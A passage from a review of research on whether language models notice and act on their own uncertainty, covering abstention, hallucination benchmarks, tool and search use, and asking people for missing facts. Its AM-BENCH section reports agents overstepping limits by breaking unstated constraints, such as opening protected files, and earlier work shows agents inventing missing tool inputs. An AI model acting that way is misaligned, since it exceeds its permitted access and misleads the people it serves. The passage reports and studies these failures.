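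The third phase tested cause and effect by activation steering, which means adding a chosen pattern to a model's internal activity while it runs. This requires access to the model's internals, so the researchers used only Gemma 3 27B. They took 50 questions that Gemma had answered correctly, 25 with high confidence and 25 with low confidence. The difference between its average internal activity in the two groups gave them a "high-confidence" direction, which they then added or subtracted on 500 other questions. Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions without steering, 66.5% with the strongest push towards low confidence, and 7.0% with the strongest push towards high confidence.

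Steering could have affected whether Gemma answered by changing how confident it was or how much confidence it required before answering. Kumaran and colleagues used a mediation analysis to estimate how much each change contributed. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift in confidence from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in the rule that turned confidence into a decision.

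The 67.1% is weaker evidence than it looks, because the analysis counted the probability of option 5, the option to abstain, as part of Gemma's confidence, and Gemma abstained whenever that option had the highest probability. The supposed cause was therefore very close to the outcome. The researchers also chose the high- and low-confidence questions by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining, so the direction they found may partly represent readiness to abstain. The second phase avoids this problem by measuring confidence on questions without an option to abstain, but it shows only a correlation.

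In the fourth phase, the researchers told the models to abstain whenever their confidence fell below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. GPT-4o's own confidence and the stated threshold had about equal influence on whether it abstained. This is good evidence of control, because the model had to combine an instruction with its own confidence, which the prompt did not contain.

Another result suggests that models draw on more than the probabilities of their answers. The researchers showed each model its earlier answer and asked how likely that answer was to be correct. These verbal ratings predicted correctness less well than the probabilities did, but they improved the prediction of abstention in all four models, even after the researchers accounted for the probabilities. A signal can therefore influence a model's decisions without being especially accurate. Even the probabilities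 predicted correctness poorly for Gemma, with an AUROC of 0.62 after rescaling.

### Confidence and the effort to solve a problem

Cao and colleagues looked at a different decision, how much to think. They tested nine models, including several released in 2026, on problems involving text, code and images. Before solving a problem, each model gave a feeling-of-knowing score, under instructions not to calculate anything. After solving it, the model gave a judgment of learning, which here means confidence in the finished answer. Higher scores of both kinds generally went with higher accuracy.

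The researchers then compared the length of each model's reasoning on its least and most confident problems. If models used their confidence sensibly to control effort, one might expect them to reason longer on problems they were less confident about. Several open-weight models (those whose parameters anyone can download) did the opposite and reasoned longer when they were confident. The Claude models often reasoned less on problems they were confident about, so for them the title's claim that models "do not act" on what they know seems too strong. But length is an ambiguous measure of control, because a hard problem may need more steps, and a model that recognises a hopeless problem might reasonably stop early.

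Cao and colleagues also built a harness that acts on the reports:

1. The model gives its feeling-of-knowing score, attempts the problem and rates its answer.
2. A small classifier takes the two scores and decides whether to accept the answer or try again. The researchers fit it separately for each model, using 100 problems with known solutions.
3. For a new attempt, the model sees its earlier answers, their ratings and the reasons for its doubts. It does not see its earlier reasoning, which might lead it to repeat the same mistake.
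4. If there were several attempts, a separate call to a language model compares them and selects one. The harness hides the confidence ratings at this stage, because they vary little between attempts at the same problem and do not reliably identify the best one.

With Claude Sonnet 4.6, the harness raised accuracy from 48.3% to 56.9% on 1,859 questions from three benchmarks. It averaged 2.4 attempts per question and raised the cost per question from $0.29 to $0.78. Making four attempts at every question and having a model choose among them gave only 53.7% accuracy and cost $1.42 per question.

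It is less clear how much of this gain comes from using confidence. On a sample of 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44.0%, a version that retried at random scored 45.7%, and the full harness, with the same average number of attempts as the random version, scored 47.0%. The 95% interval for the full harness runs from 37% to 57%, so the sample is far too small to tell the versions apart. Confidence did help the harness decide when to stop. The first attempts it accepted were correct 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for random retrying.

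Additional attempts also helped much more when the model had doubts. On problems where Sonnet 4.6 had low confidence in its first answer, the harness raised accuracy from 16% to 42%. On high-confidence problems, accuracy fell slightly, from 67% to 64%. These results support spending effort where confidence is low. They also show that Sonnet's reports contained useful information that its own reasoning had not fully exploited, although it took a classifier trained on marked answers to exploit it. (Whether a model with such a classifier attached directs its own inquiry is part of the dispute over agency.)

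### How both results can hold

Confidence governs behaviour in Kumaran and colleagues' study but mostly does not in Cao and colleagues', perhaps because only the first study put the decision in front of the model. Its prompt listed abstention as option 5, explained when to choose it and asked for a single number. Cao and colleagues measured whether models reason longer when they are unsure, without being asked to. To do that, a model has to treat its doubt as a reason to continue when no prompt presents continuing as an option.

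A likely explanation is that a model's confidence influences its choice when the prompt offers one, but low confidence often doesn't lead it to think further or seek more evidence without being prompted. In the bakery, an agent with doubts about its plan might well tick a box marked "unsure, ask the driver" if the dispatch form had one, but might send the plan if it didn't.

Other experiments fit this explanation. The first prompt that Kumaran and colleagues used to set a threshold had little effect on Gemma, which abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the threshold reached 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at a threshold of 100%. Zhang and Li's agents often chose the option that the data were insufficient once it was listed. The search agents in *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* had to decide for themselves when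 to stop, and they rarely based that decision on their own judgments of the evidence.

However, the two studies also differ in their models, tasks and measures of confidence, and any of these differences could explain part of the contrast. Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether reasoning models use confidence to decide when to check a step or abandon an approach. A better test would give the same models the same questions and vary only whether the prompt mentions that they can seek more evidence. Even then, a model that doubts its answer could be right to stop, because whether another search is worth the effort depends on the value of the information it would provide.

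### Knowing more and guessing less

Whether a model abstains also depends on how readily it guesses, which can change independently of how much it knows. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) introduced a test of factual recall that measures both. The firm Artificial Analysis runs the test, and its current version has 3,000 questions in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Models answer in their own words, without search tools.

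The firm's page for the current test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, gives an exact definition of what it calls the hallucination rate:

hallucination rate = incorrect / (incorrect + partial + not attempted)

This formula leaves out correct answers, so the hallucination rate measures how often a model answers wrongly, rather than declining, when it doesn't answer correctly. A model that gets 70 of 100 questions right, gets 18 wrong and declines 12 has a hallucination rate of 18/30, or 60%, although only 18 of the 88 answers it gave, about 20%, were wrong.

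Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort and Gemini 4 Argon at high effort have the lowest rates on the page, at 4% each. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, is next at 8%. A model can get a low rate by declining nearly everything, so a low rate alone does not show good monitoring.

Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy on the test, but it seems to guess often when it doesn't know the answer. At maximum effort, it answers 79% of the questions correctly. Its net score, which is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of incorrect ones, is 67. It must therefore answer about 12% of the questions incorrectly, which is more than half of the 21% that it does not get right. It still has the best net score because its accuracy is so high.

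Successive versions of Google's Gemini show the two changing separately. As The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* describes, Gemini 3 Pro knew more than earlier models, but its hallucination rate of 88% was the same as that of Gemini 2.5 Pro. With the next version, knowledge stayed about the same and guessing fell. Artificial Analysis recorded accuracies of 56% for Gemini 3 Pro and 55% for Gemini 3.1 Pro, while the hallucination rate dropped by 38 percentage points, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview tops Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index*. (These figures come from the original version of the test, which included easier questions, so they are not comparable with those for the models of late 2026.)

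### Does training reward guessing?

A common explanation for guessing is that developers train and select models on tests that reward it. Jackson, Keating and colleagues cite Kalai and colleagues (2025) for this argument, and Artificial Analysis (2025) made it when launching the benchmark. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer loses λ points. A model whose answer has probability *p* of being correct can expect *p* − λ(1 − *p*) points from giving it, so answering beats declining only if

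*p* > λ / (1 + λ)

Most benchmarks do not penalise wrong answers, so the penalty λ is 0 and a guess is worthwhile if it has any chance of being right. In AA-Omniscience's net score, λ is 1, so a model should answer only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If λ is 3, it should answer only if it is more than 75% likely to be right. A model trained on scoring with no penalty would gain nothing by saying that it doesn't know, however good its monitoring was.

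The argument shows that the incentive exists, but not how much of the guessing it causes. Companies rarely publish the details of the rewards they use in training. In the tests by Kumaran and colleagues, GPT-4o had a tipping point of 77%, which would be expected if the penalty for a wrong answer were about 3.3 times the reward for a right one. The prompt had urged caution, but a model with a fixed habit of guessing would not have declined more than half of the questions. Abstention in the second phase ranged from 27% to 82% across the four models, and Kumaran and colleagues leave open whether training objectives, human feedback or something else explains these differences.

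Liu, Gani and colleagues describe work by Simhi and colleagues in which models gave false answers with high certainty rather than guessing. Penalties for wrong answers would not make a model decline these questions unless training also improved its estimate of *p*. The incentive therefore seems a good explanation for why models answer when they are unsure, but not for the errors they make with high certainty.

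### What abstention achieves and costs

Developers can evidently reduce guessing. Besides the change in Gemini, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for its predecessor, and modestly higher accuracy. These comparisons are between finished products, so they cannot isolate the effect of any one training method.

Published methods for teaching models to abstain usually take the signal for when to decline from outside the model's own decisions. Kumaran and colleagues describe two such methods. Tjandra and colleagues use semantic entropy, a measure of how much a model's answers differ in meaning when it answers the same question several times, and train the model to abstain on questions with high entropy. Chuang and colleagues train models to produce special confidence markers. Kumaran and colleagues object that a model trained this way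 might only learn which kinds of question to decline, without consulting its own confidence. It could then stop guessing about obscure awards but still guess about something its training never covered, such as when a driver has to be back.

Abstaining can lose answers that a model would have gotten right. Gemini appears to have lost few. The published rates imply that, per hundred questions, wrong answers fell from roughly 39 to 23 between Gemini 3 Pro and 3.1 Pro, while correct answers fell by only one. The loss would be larger if Gemini 3.1 Pro could have answered more questions correctly than its predecessor but abstained on some of them.

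The tradeoff was much worse for GPT-4o when Kumaran and colleagues gave it the option to abstain. It gave 229 fewer wrong answers but also 337 fewer correct ones. Abstaining at that rate is worthwhile only if avoiding a wrong answer matters at least about one and a half times as much as getting a right one. A doctor asking about a drug dose would probably accept that tradeoff, but someone using the model for a pub quiz would not. If the model were better at telling its right answers from its wrong ones, both users would lose fewer correct answers, because more of the answers it withheld would be wrong.

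Since the right threshold depends on the use, a user could instead state it in the prompt, as Kumaran and colleagues did in their fourth phase. The models followed such instructions only loosely. GPT-4o was more cautious than instructed. With a stated threshold of about 46%, it was as likely to abstain as to answer when its confidence was 80%. A user who wanted it to answer whenever it was 80% sure would have had to state a threshold much lower than 80%.

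## Deciding what to find out and when to stop

An agent that doubts its answer can guess, abstain, or look for more evidence. Looking for evidence takes time and money, and may turn up nothing. In 1966, Ronald Howard set out decision theory's standard rule for when it is worthwhile. The rule depends on the value of information, the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it.

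Liu and colleagues state the rule in terms of epistemic actions. Let I be the evidence an agent has now, *e* an epistemic action such as a search, I_e the evidence after that action, and c(*e*) its cost. V(I) is the value the agent can expect from its later decision if it decides on evidence I. The agent should choose the action that maximises

E[V(I_e)] − c(*e*)

The options include committing at once, which costs nothing and leaves the evidence unchanged.

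### A worked example

Suppose that a delivery plan that works is worth 1 to the bakery, a plan that fails costs 4, and a message to the driver costs 0.1 and settles the matter. If the current plan has probability *p* of working, sending it now is worth

*p* − 4(1 − *p*) = 5*p* − 4

Asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, because the agent will then send a plan that works. Sending the plan now is worth 5*p* − 4, where *p* is the agent's confidence that the plan works. That is 0 at 80% confidence, so the agent should ask, and 0.95 at 99%, so it should send the plan. The two options are worth the same at 98%, where 5*p* − 4 = 0.9.

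The threshold depends on the stakes. If a failed plan cost only 1, the break-even point would be 95%, and if a message cost 0.5, it would be 90%. The threshold α in the first section's rule for using tools could be calculated the same way rather than chosen by intuition.

The rule depends on an accurate estimate of *p*. An agent that puts its chance of being right at 99%, but is right 80% of the time, expects 0.95 from sending its plan, so it skips a message that would have earned it 0.9. Sending the plan earns it 0 on average.

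Most searches are less dependable than a message to the driver. When an agent is 80% confident, a search with a penalty of 0.1 is worthwhile only if it has more than a 10% chance of settling the question. The agent should lower its estimate of that chance after each failure, because failures are evidence that the source doesn't work. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the source works, and that a working source settles the question on half of all attempts. The first search then has a 25% chance of success. After one failure the chance is 17%, after two it is 10%, and after three it is below 6%, so the agent should stop.

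### Options the rule cannot supply

The rule ranks the options an agent has, but it can't add to them. If the bakery's agent considers only searching the records and calling the map service, it will do one of those or send the plan, and it won't message the driver. Liu and colleagues' three modes of epistemic action (acquiring, transforming and probing evidence) can help identify missing options. In ScienceWorld, a simulated laboratory, an agent can find out whether an unknown material conducts electricity by building a circuit with it. An agent that can only search and retrieve documents couldn't run that experiment, even if it estimated the value of every search perfectly.

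Acquiring more evidence can expose private information, transforming evidence can discard part of it, and probing can change more than the agent intended.

Liu and colleagues propose a test of whether an agent can recognise what it needs without being told. The evaluator would choose tasks that require a missing observation, a new representation or a controlled experiment, and give the same task to two agents with the same model and ordinary actions. One agent would be told explicitly to take the necessary action. The other could take the same action but would not be told when to use it. In the bakery, one agent would be told to ask when the driver has to be back, and the other would only be able to send messages. If only the instructed agent produced a good plan, the weakness would lie in recognising the need, since both can carry out the action. This test would help settle whether models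 act on their doubts only when a prompt offers them the choice, which the previous section left open.

Under the rule, information also has value only for the decision at hand. *The Epistemic and the Zetetic* (2020), by the philosopher Jane Friedman, examines a related problem ("zetetic" means having to do with inquiry). Suppose someone wants to know how many windows the Chrysler Building has, so she stands outside and counts them. The street around her offers excellent evidence about hundreds of other things, and a familiar norm of belief permits her to judge whatever her evidence supports. But if she attends to the street she will lose count, so the norm of doing what her inquiry requires forbids those judgments. Friedman takes this conflict as a reason to reconsider the familiar norms of belief.

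An agent faces the same conflict when its context is full of material. While looking for the driver's return time, the bakery's agent might come across evidence that a customer has paid twice. The evidence doesn't affect the morning's routes, so it has no value for that decision, but the manager would presumably still want to know about it.

### Can a model apply the rule?

*Calibrate-Then-Act* (Ding, Tomlin and Durrett, 2026) tested a small model, Qwen3-8B, on a puzzle in which one of three boxes holds a prize. The model could check boxes before committing to one, but each check multiplied its final reward by a discount γ between 0 and 1. The best policy is to commit once some box has a probability above γ of holding the prize, and otherwise to check the most likely box.

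When the prompt included the probabilities and the model could reason before answering, it followed the best policy in 94% of 100 cases. With the probabilities but no chance to reason first, it did so in only 20%. Without the probabilities it did so in 23%, but that result is weak evidence about its reasoning because the best policy depends on them.

Ding and colleagues also gave the model 1,000 factual questions with no probabilities attached and let it decide whether to search, reducing its reward if it did. They asked the model how confident it was, then used its record on other questions to correct its stated confidence. This cut its calibration error from 0.62 to 0.03. Yet putting the corrected figures in the prompt raised the average reward only from 0.283 to 0.293, possibly because this kind of correction improves calibration but not discrimination.

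### Needless and missing tool calls

Whether a tool call is needless depends on whether the model could have answered without it. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) had four small models attempt each question ten times without tools, and counted a tool as necessary for a model if it failed at least once. They then offered the models a calculator for 4,000 arithmetic problems and a search tool for 817 factual questions. The table shows needless calls and missing calls as percentages of all questions.

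| Model | Arithmetic, needless | Arithmetic, missing | Factual, needless | Factual, missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 38.2 | 3.5 | 13.2 | 17.9 |
| Qwen3-4B | 12.0 | 14.5 | 23.1 | 18.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 8.4 | 30.1 | 14.9 | 15.9 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 15.0 | 39.0 | 12.7 | 20.1 |

The models don't consistently overuse or underuse tools. Qwen3-8B used the calculator far too often, but on factual questions it skipped needed searches more often than it made unnecessary ones. A mismatch between needing a tool and using it isn't always a mistake. A model that is right nine times out of ten without the tool counts as needing it, but if a wrong answer carried no penalty and a call carried a penalty of 0.1, the model would do equally well with or without the call.

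Larger models also call tools without much regard to need. Zeng, You and colleagues (2026), in *The Tool-Overuse Illusion*, tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3, on school mathematics. The models averaged 0.53 tool calls on problems they could usually solve unaided and 0.58 on problems they usually couldn't. Having the tools raised accuracy on the hard problems from 16% to 46% but lowered it on the easy ones from 93% to 86%. (Both changes may be somewhat exaggerated. The researchers sorted the problems by the models' unaided scores, and extreme scores tend to move back towards the average on a second measurement.)

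Researchers disagree about the cause. Zeng and colleagues found that models' tool use hardly varied with how often they could solve a problem unaided, and argue that models misjudge what they know. Cheng and colleagues attribute most of the failure to models not acting on what they know. They trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it needed a tool. In most of the mismatches they traced between need and tool use, the classifier was right about the need, but the model did the opposite. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports AUROCs of 0.89 to 0.96 for similar classifiers on six models.

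The behavioural evidence fits both explanations, since a model that ignored an accurate signal would also call tools regardless of need. The classifier results don't show which is right either, because a classifier trained on marked answers could learn that long sums are hard whether or not the model treats their length as a sign of its own limits. The classifiers do pick up usable information, though. When Cheng and colleagues forced or blocked tool calls according to the classifier, mismatches in Qwen3-8B's arithmetic fell from 42% to 9%.

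Instructions are a much less selective remedy. When Sun and colleagues told models that tools were expensive and should be used sparingly, the models made fewer necessary calls as well as fewer unnecessary ones. For each call it avoided, Qwen3-4B lost about two and a half times as much accuracy on hard tasks as on easy ones.

Training may be part of the cause. Zeng and colleagues found that tool calls increased during training that rewarded only correct final answers. Such a reward sets c(*e*) to zero, and an agent that loses nothing by searching should search whenever it might help. Two trained agents in tests reported by *SAAS* (2026) came close to this, searching on practically every question they could have answered without searching. The paper's proposed system, which penalises unnecessary searches, still searched on 45.9% of those questions.

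### When more evidence makes an agent worse

Free information never has negative value for an ideal reasoner, because it can ignore whatever doesn't help, but language models often can't. In *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,188 questions. Half had no definite answer, such as "What is the capital of Georgia?", which could mean the country or the US state. Access to search raised average accuracy on the answerable questions from 55.5% to 68.8%, but it lowered the rate at which models correctly declined to answer the others by six or seven percentage points, to 47.7%.

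More than half of that decline came from one small model, Hermes3-3B, which fell from 60.8% to 27.5%. The other eight fell by about 2.5 points on average. Searching therefore does only modest harm to abstention in most of these models, but its cost is substantial. In a separate test of o4-mini, accuracy levelled off at around seven searches, while the cost per correct response kept rising.

Searching again can also lead an agent away from an answer it has already found. *MetaRAG* (2026) describes an agent whose first search identified the right actor, Toby Kebbell. A measure of the agent's belief indicated that it could answer at that point, but it searched again, switched to Tom Hiddleston and gave a wrong answer.

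Having a tool available can make a model answer fewer questions, even when it doesn't call the tool. In *When Tools Get in the Way* (2026), six models answered 98.2% of questions when they had no tool, but only 63.5% when a related, unnecessary tool was available. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite fell from 99.4% to 23.4%, although it called the tool in only 7.8% of trials, so counting needless calls would miss most of the drop.

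### How search agents use what they find

SeekBench, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, examines the steps of a search as well as its result. Its creators, in *Do LLM Agents Know How to Ground, Recover, and Assess?*, had three experts label 190 records of agents at work, with over 1,800 steps. A language model then applied the same labels to 28,493 records from seven sets of questions. Evidence counts as good if it is both clear and sufficient to answer the question. The labels support three measures:

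- Grounding is the share of reasoning steps whose factual claims the retrieved evidence supports.
- Recovery is how quickly agents get from inadequate evidence to good evidence or a correct answer.
- Calibration, in a different sense from the previous section's, is answering when the evidence is good and only then.

All the agents were built on the same small model, Qwen2.5-7B. In 63% of its runs, the original model answered without ever having good evidence. Versions trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, did so in 35%. But the trained agents also more often failed to answer when they had good evidence, in 8.5% of runs compared with 3%. The combined calibration error fell only slightly, from 0.329 to 0.309. Training seems mainly to have made the agents slower to answer, whether or not they had good evidence.

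Agents recovered fastest when they refined a query or followed up on a result, and repeating a query barely helped. Grounding was poor throughout. The best score, 0.27, came from the untrained model with a few examples in its prompt. However, the scoring rules count a step as ungrounded if it contains a plan but no factual claim, so some of the low scores are due more to this rule than to poor reasoning.

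Even experts can find it hard to tell when a search is unnecessary. The SeekBench paper describes an agent that was asked who won the first *Celebrity Big Brother* on Channel 5. The agent found that Jack Dee had won the first series in 2001, then searched further to clarify which series the question meant. The paper calls these further searches unnecessary and counts the agent's eventual answer, Jack Dee, as correct. But the 2001 series was not on Channel 5, which took over the programme only in 2011, so the agent's doubt was reasonable and its answer was wrong.

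On harder questions, most searches find no new relevant documents. In *Diagnosing Search Behavior and Failure Modes in Long-Horizon Search Agents*, Liu, Mao and colleagues (2026) ran six open-weight agents on 830 questions about a fixed collection of documents, which human annotators had marked for relevance. Between 77.5% and 93.6% of search episodes (a search and any reading that followed it) turned up no new relevant document. The most accurate agent, GLM 5.1, answered 74.1% of the questions correctly, with a median of 14 searches per question. The least accurate, gpt-oss-120b, answered 38.0% correctly, with a median of 33.

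Runs that ended in a wrong answer were 1.9 to 2.9 times as long as successful ones. Liu, Mao and colleagues describe most of this extra length as rational continuation, since the agent still lacks the answer. By the value-of-information rule, however, another search is worthwhile only if it has a reasonable chance of finding the answer, and that chance shrinks if an agent keeps rephrasing a failed query. The case for continuing is weaker still once an agent has found a document that contains the answer, and 58% to 74% of the episodes after that point added no new evidence.

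Some of these searches were more useful than they look, because they ruled out wrong answers. One question described a US state by several clues and asked about its official bird. Kimi K2.6 tested one state capital after another until it reached Idaho. The searches that eliminated the other states may not have returned any relevant documents, but they led the model to the answer.

### What decides when agents stop

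*Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* separates three things that might make an agent stop searching: the number of steps so far, an approaching deadline, and the evidence. All the agents whose judgments the researchers recorded called results from a failing source useless 97–100% of the time. To see whether these judgments influenced the agents' decisions, the researchers compared how often agents answered at the same step after two kinds of history. In one, every result so far had seemed useless, while in the other, the latest result had seemed useless but an earlier one had seemed useful. If accumulated failures make an agent give up on a source, it should answer more often after the first kind of history. None of the four main open-weight models did so without help.

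Persisting often led a model to miss questions it could have answered correctly. On 284 questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 judged five results in a row useless. When left to continue on its own, it answered only one of these questions, but it got 114 right when the harness made it answer after the fifth useless result.

At first the prompt mentioned neither a limit on searches nor a cost, so the agents might have had good reason to continue. The researchers therefore tried adding each:

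- When the prompt stated a limit of eight actions, the three smaller open-weight models mostly answered on the eighth. When the limit was sixteen, they answered on the sixteenth, with no gain in success. This is not irrational if searches are free.
- When each call also cost 0.05, against a reward of 1 for a correct answer, those three models still waited for the deadline. Claude Haiku 4.5 answered almost every question, but regardless of its evidence.

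Telling the models to answer after five useless results in a row worked only partly. The rule worked when the harness enforced it by removing every option except answering. Averaged over sources that failed, recovered or worked throughout, enforcement raised Haiku's success rate from 50% to 60%. Claude Sonnet 5 was the only model whose unaided stopping partly followed the evidence, but it still used up its whole budget on 45% of the questions where the enforced rule would have stopped it.

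A limit of five works in this experiment because sources recovered after at most three failures or not at all. If a source takes longer to recover, the same rule can make the model stop just before the useful result arrives. An agent that estimated the chance of recovery itself could adjust when it stops. Under the enforced rule, the model judges each result, but a programmer has decided when it should stop.

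A harness can also correct the opposite fault, stopping too early. *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026) describes research agents that tended to settle on the first defensible explanation and write their report after one shallow pass. An external loop made them continue. In one case, the loop prevented an agent from finishing with a candidate whose advantage over the baseline was within the noise. In another, the agent did the extra work and still kept the baseline.

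## Asking people for missing information

The bakery's agent can learn the driver's 10:00 limit only by asking, which takes three skills. It has to recognise that something is missing, choose a question whose answer could change the plan, and ask while there is still time to use the answer. An agent can have one of these skills without the others. It might suspect that the request is incomplete but ask about parking, or it might wait until the vans have left to ask when the driver has to be back.

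### Recognising that something is missing

*AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews earlier tests, which suggest that agents often overlook missing information or make it up. Agents that lacked an input for a tool tended to invent it rather than ask for it. Ten models asked too few questions, and this got worse as conversations went on.

Deciding when to ask is difficult partly because low confidence can have different causes. A shopping agent may be unsure because many products look alike, or because the customer wrote only "find me a shirt", with no size or colour. It should choose carefully in the first case and ask in the second. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) therefore has agents report two numbers at every step: their confidence in the next action and how incomplete the request seems. If the second number reaches a threshold, the harness replaces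 the action with a request for clarification.

Matsnev deliberately left information out of half the test tasks. The main score combined the share of incomplete tasks that an agent caught with the share of its requests for information that were warranted. In a simulated household, this score was on average 73% higher across five models when the prompt told them to look for gaps than when it asked for a single confidence rating. The result doesn't show that the models would look for gaps without being told.

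### Unclear goals and unclear limits

Some gaps are much easier to notice than others. *AM-BENCH* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) has six incomplete versions of each of 48 tasks, such as setting folder permissions or compiling a sales report. In each version, the goal, the context (for example, which data source to use) or the constraints on the agent's actions are ambiguous or missing. The researchers ran five models in four harnesses, three times on each version, a total of 20,160 runs.

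A run counted as completed if it produced the required result through the required steps, and as compliant if it respected every restriction in the full version of the task. The table gives percentages of runs.

| What was unclear | Completed | Compliant | Both | Agent asked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77.0 | 98.7 | 76.5 | – |
| Goal, ambiguous | 25.9 | 94.3 | 25.0 | 13.2 |
| Goal, missing | 13.8 | 92.5 | 12.5 | 31.8 |
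| Context, ambiguous | 30.4 | 91.7 | 27.8 | 11.7 |
| Context, missing | 21.0 | 91.9 | 19.4 | 15.6 |
| Constraints, ambiguous | 72.3 | 46.6 | 33.7 | 5.8 |
| Constraints, missing | 77.5 | 4.7 | 0.0 | 4.9 |

Unclear goals reduced completion by an average of 57 percentage points, while unclear constraints reduced completion by only 2 points but reduced compliance by 73.

The failures of compliance are harder to notice because the agent still finishes the work. If an agent lacks information about what to produce, the user sees that the report is missing, but an agent that lacks information about what it may not do still delivers a report that looks right. Suppose the bakery's agent discovered the 10:00 limit by opening the driver's medical file. The plan would be correct, and only the access log would show that the agent had opened a file it wasn't allowed to open. The agent would also have little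 sign of the problem, since none of its steps would fail.

However, the compliance figures partly reflect how Huang and colleagues wrote the tasks. The full version of a meeting-scheduling task includes a rule against opening certain protected files. The version with missing constraints omits that rule and includes an instruction to use "any readiness or validation material that appears useful". An agent that opened the files was following its instructions, but the researchers scored it against a rule it had never seen. The ambiguous version is a fairer test because it still prohibits secret material, though its tool descriptions present the protected files as part of the normal submission.

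Nobody answered the agents' questions in this experiment. To estimate what answers would have achieved, Huang and colleagues replaced the result of each run that asked with the average result of the same model and harness on the full task. This raised the success rate from 12.5% to 36.6% when the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2% when constraints were missing. The few runs that asked about missing constraints would have succeeded about 65% of the time, so the main problem was that agents rarely asked. Agents also sometimes stopped without asking. In one pairing of model and harness, 112 runs with a missing goal stopped short without breaking a rule, but only 55 of them requested clarification.

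Request rates varied more by harness (standard deviation of 7.4 percentage points) than by model (3.9). Almost all the variation between harnesses came from NullClaw, where agents asked in 26.6% of runs, compared with 8.5–10.7% in the other three. Without NullClaw, request rates varied more by model than by harness. NullClaw's effect also depended on the model. DeepSeek V4 Pro asked in 47.3% of its runs in NullClaw and 3.0% in OpenClaw, another harness, while GPT-5.6 Sol asked less often in NullClaw (10.5%) than in OpenClaw (19.4%).

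### Choosing the question that matters

An agent that knows its information is incomplete still has to decide what to ask about. *From Questions to Decisions* (Tang, Fan and colleagues, 2026) introduces Ask2Decide, a benchmark that tests this with 43 planning tasks in areas such as routing, scheduling and staffing. In each task, an operator, played by a person or a language model, knows several facts that appear in neither the request nor the records, such as that a driver must return by 10:00.

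The agent can question the operator, who may send up to 15 messages. It can also use a solver, a program that finds the best plan for a precisely stated problem. The operator answers only questions about specific objects, because otherwise an agent could ask "any other constraints?" and receive everything at once. The agent is told that its first plan counts. If the operator rejects that plan, the agent may revise it twice, and the researchers score the last version separately.

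To measure how much each hidden fact matters, Tang and colleagues first define the loss of a plan. A plan that would not work has a loss of 1. Any other plan loses the fraction by which it falls short of the best one, up to a maximum of 1. The regret of not knowing a fact *h* is then

regret(*h*) = min over plans *x* of max{ loss(*x*) if the records are right, loss(*x*) if *h* holds }

Each possible plan has a loss in each of the two cases. The safest plan is the one whose larger loss is smallest, and the regret is that loss.

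In a ride-planning task, the agent must take passengers from door to door with two vehicles, over the shortest total distance. The records allow vehicle 1 to return as late as 11:40, but today it must be back by 10:00. Suppose the agent knows only the records:

- If it chooses the shortest plan for an 11:40 return and the real limit is 10:00, the plan fails and the loss is 1.
- If it chooses the shortest plan for a 10:00 return and the real limit is 11:40, the plan works but is 35.3% longer than it needed to be, a loss of 0.353.

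The early return is the safer assumption, so the regret is 0.353. Vehicle 2 also has an unrecorded limit, 10:40, but the same plan is best whether or not that limit holds, so its regret is zero. Tang and colleagues use the term "twin" for a fact like this, which has the same form as a fact that matters and seems just as important but doesn't change which plan is best.

The regret from not knowing a fact also depends on what else the agent knows. For vehicle 1's return time, the regret falls to 0.007 once the agent has all the other hidden facts. For a rule that no passenger may ride for more than 25 minutes, it rises from zero to 0.141. A shortest plan based only on the records already keeps every ride within the limit, but the shortest plan based on the other hidden facts as well would break it. An agent should therefore reconsider which question is best after every answer.

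A fact can change the value of the outcome and still not be worth asking about. In a task about blending sweets, the true price of glucose syrup lowers the best possible profit from $3,250 to $2,800 but doesn't change the best blend, so the regret from not knowing the price is zero.

Tang and colleagues tested four models, with a language model as the operator. When the models had all the facts from the start, their first plans were unworkable on 5–28% of tasks, compared with 58–98% when they had to ask. The last two columns below give the share of facts the model learned before its first plan.

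| Model | Questions per task | First plan unworkable | Loss after asking | Loss with all facts | Facts that matter | Twins |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 8.2 | 58% | 0.60 | 0.03 | 52% | 41% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 3.9 | 79% | 0.80 | 0.06 | 39% | 32% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.9 | 81% | 0.82 | 0.26 | 43% | 38% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 0.6 | 98% | 0.98 | 0.17 | 3% | 0% |

Missing information hurt every model's results more than weak planning did. GPT-6.1 Sol planned almost perfectly when it had the facts, but more than half of its plans failed when it had to obtain them. GLM-5.3 Flash hardly asked at all. The other three models learned 39–52% of the facts that mattered and 32–41% of the twins, so their questions only slightly favored the facts that mattered. On 17 larger tasks, this preference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol asked 11.2 questions per task and learned 37% of the facts that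 mattered and 39% of the twins.

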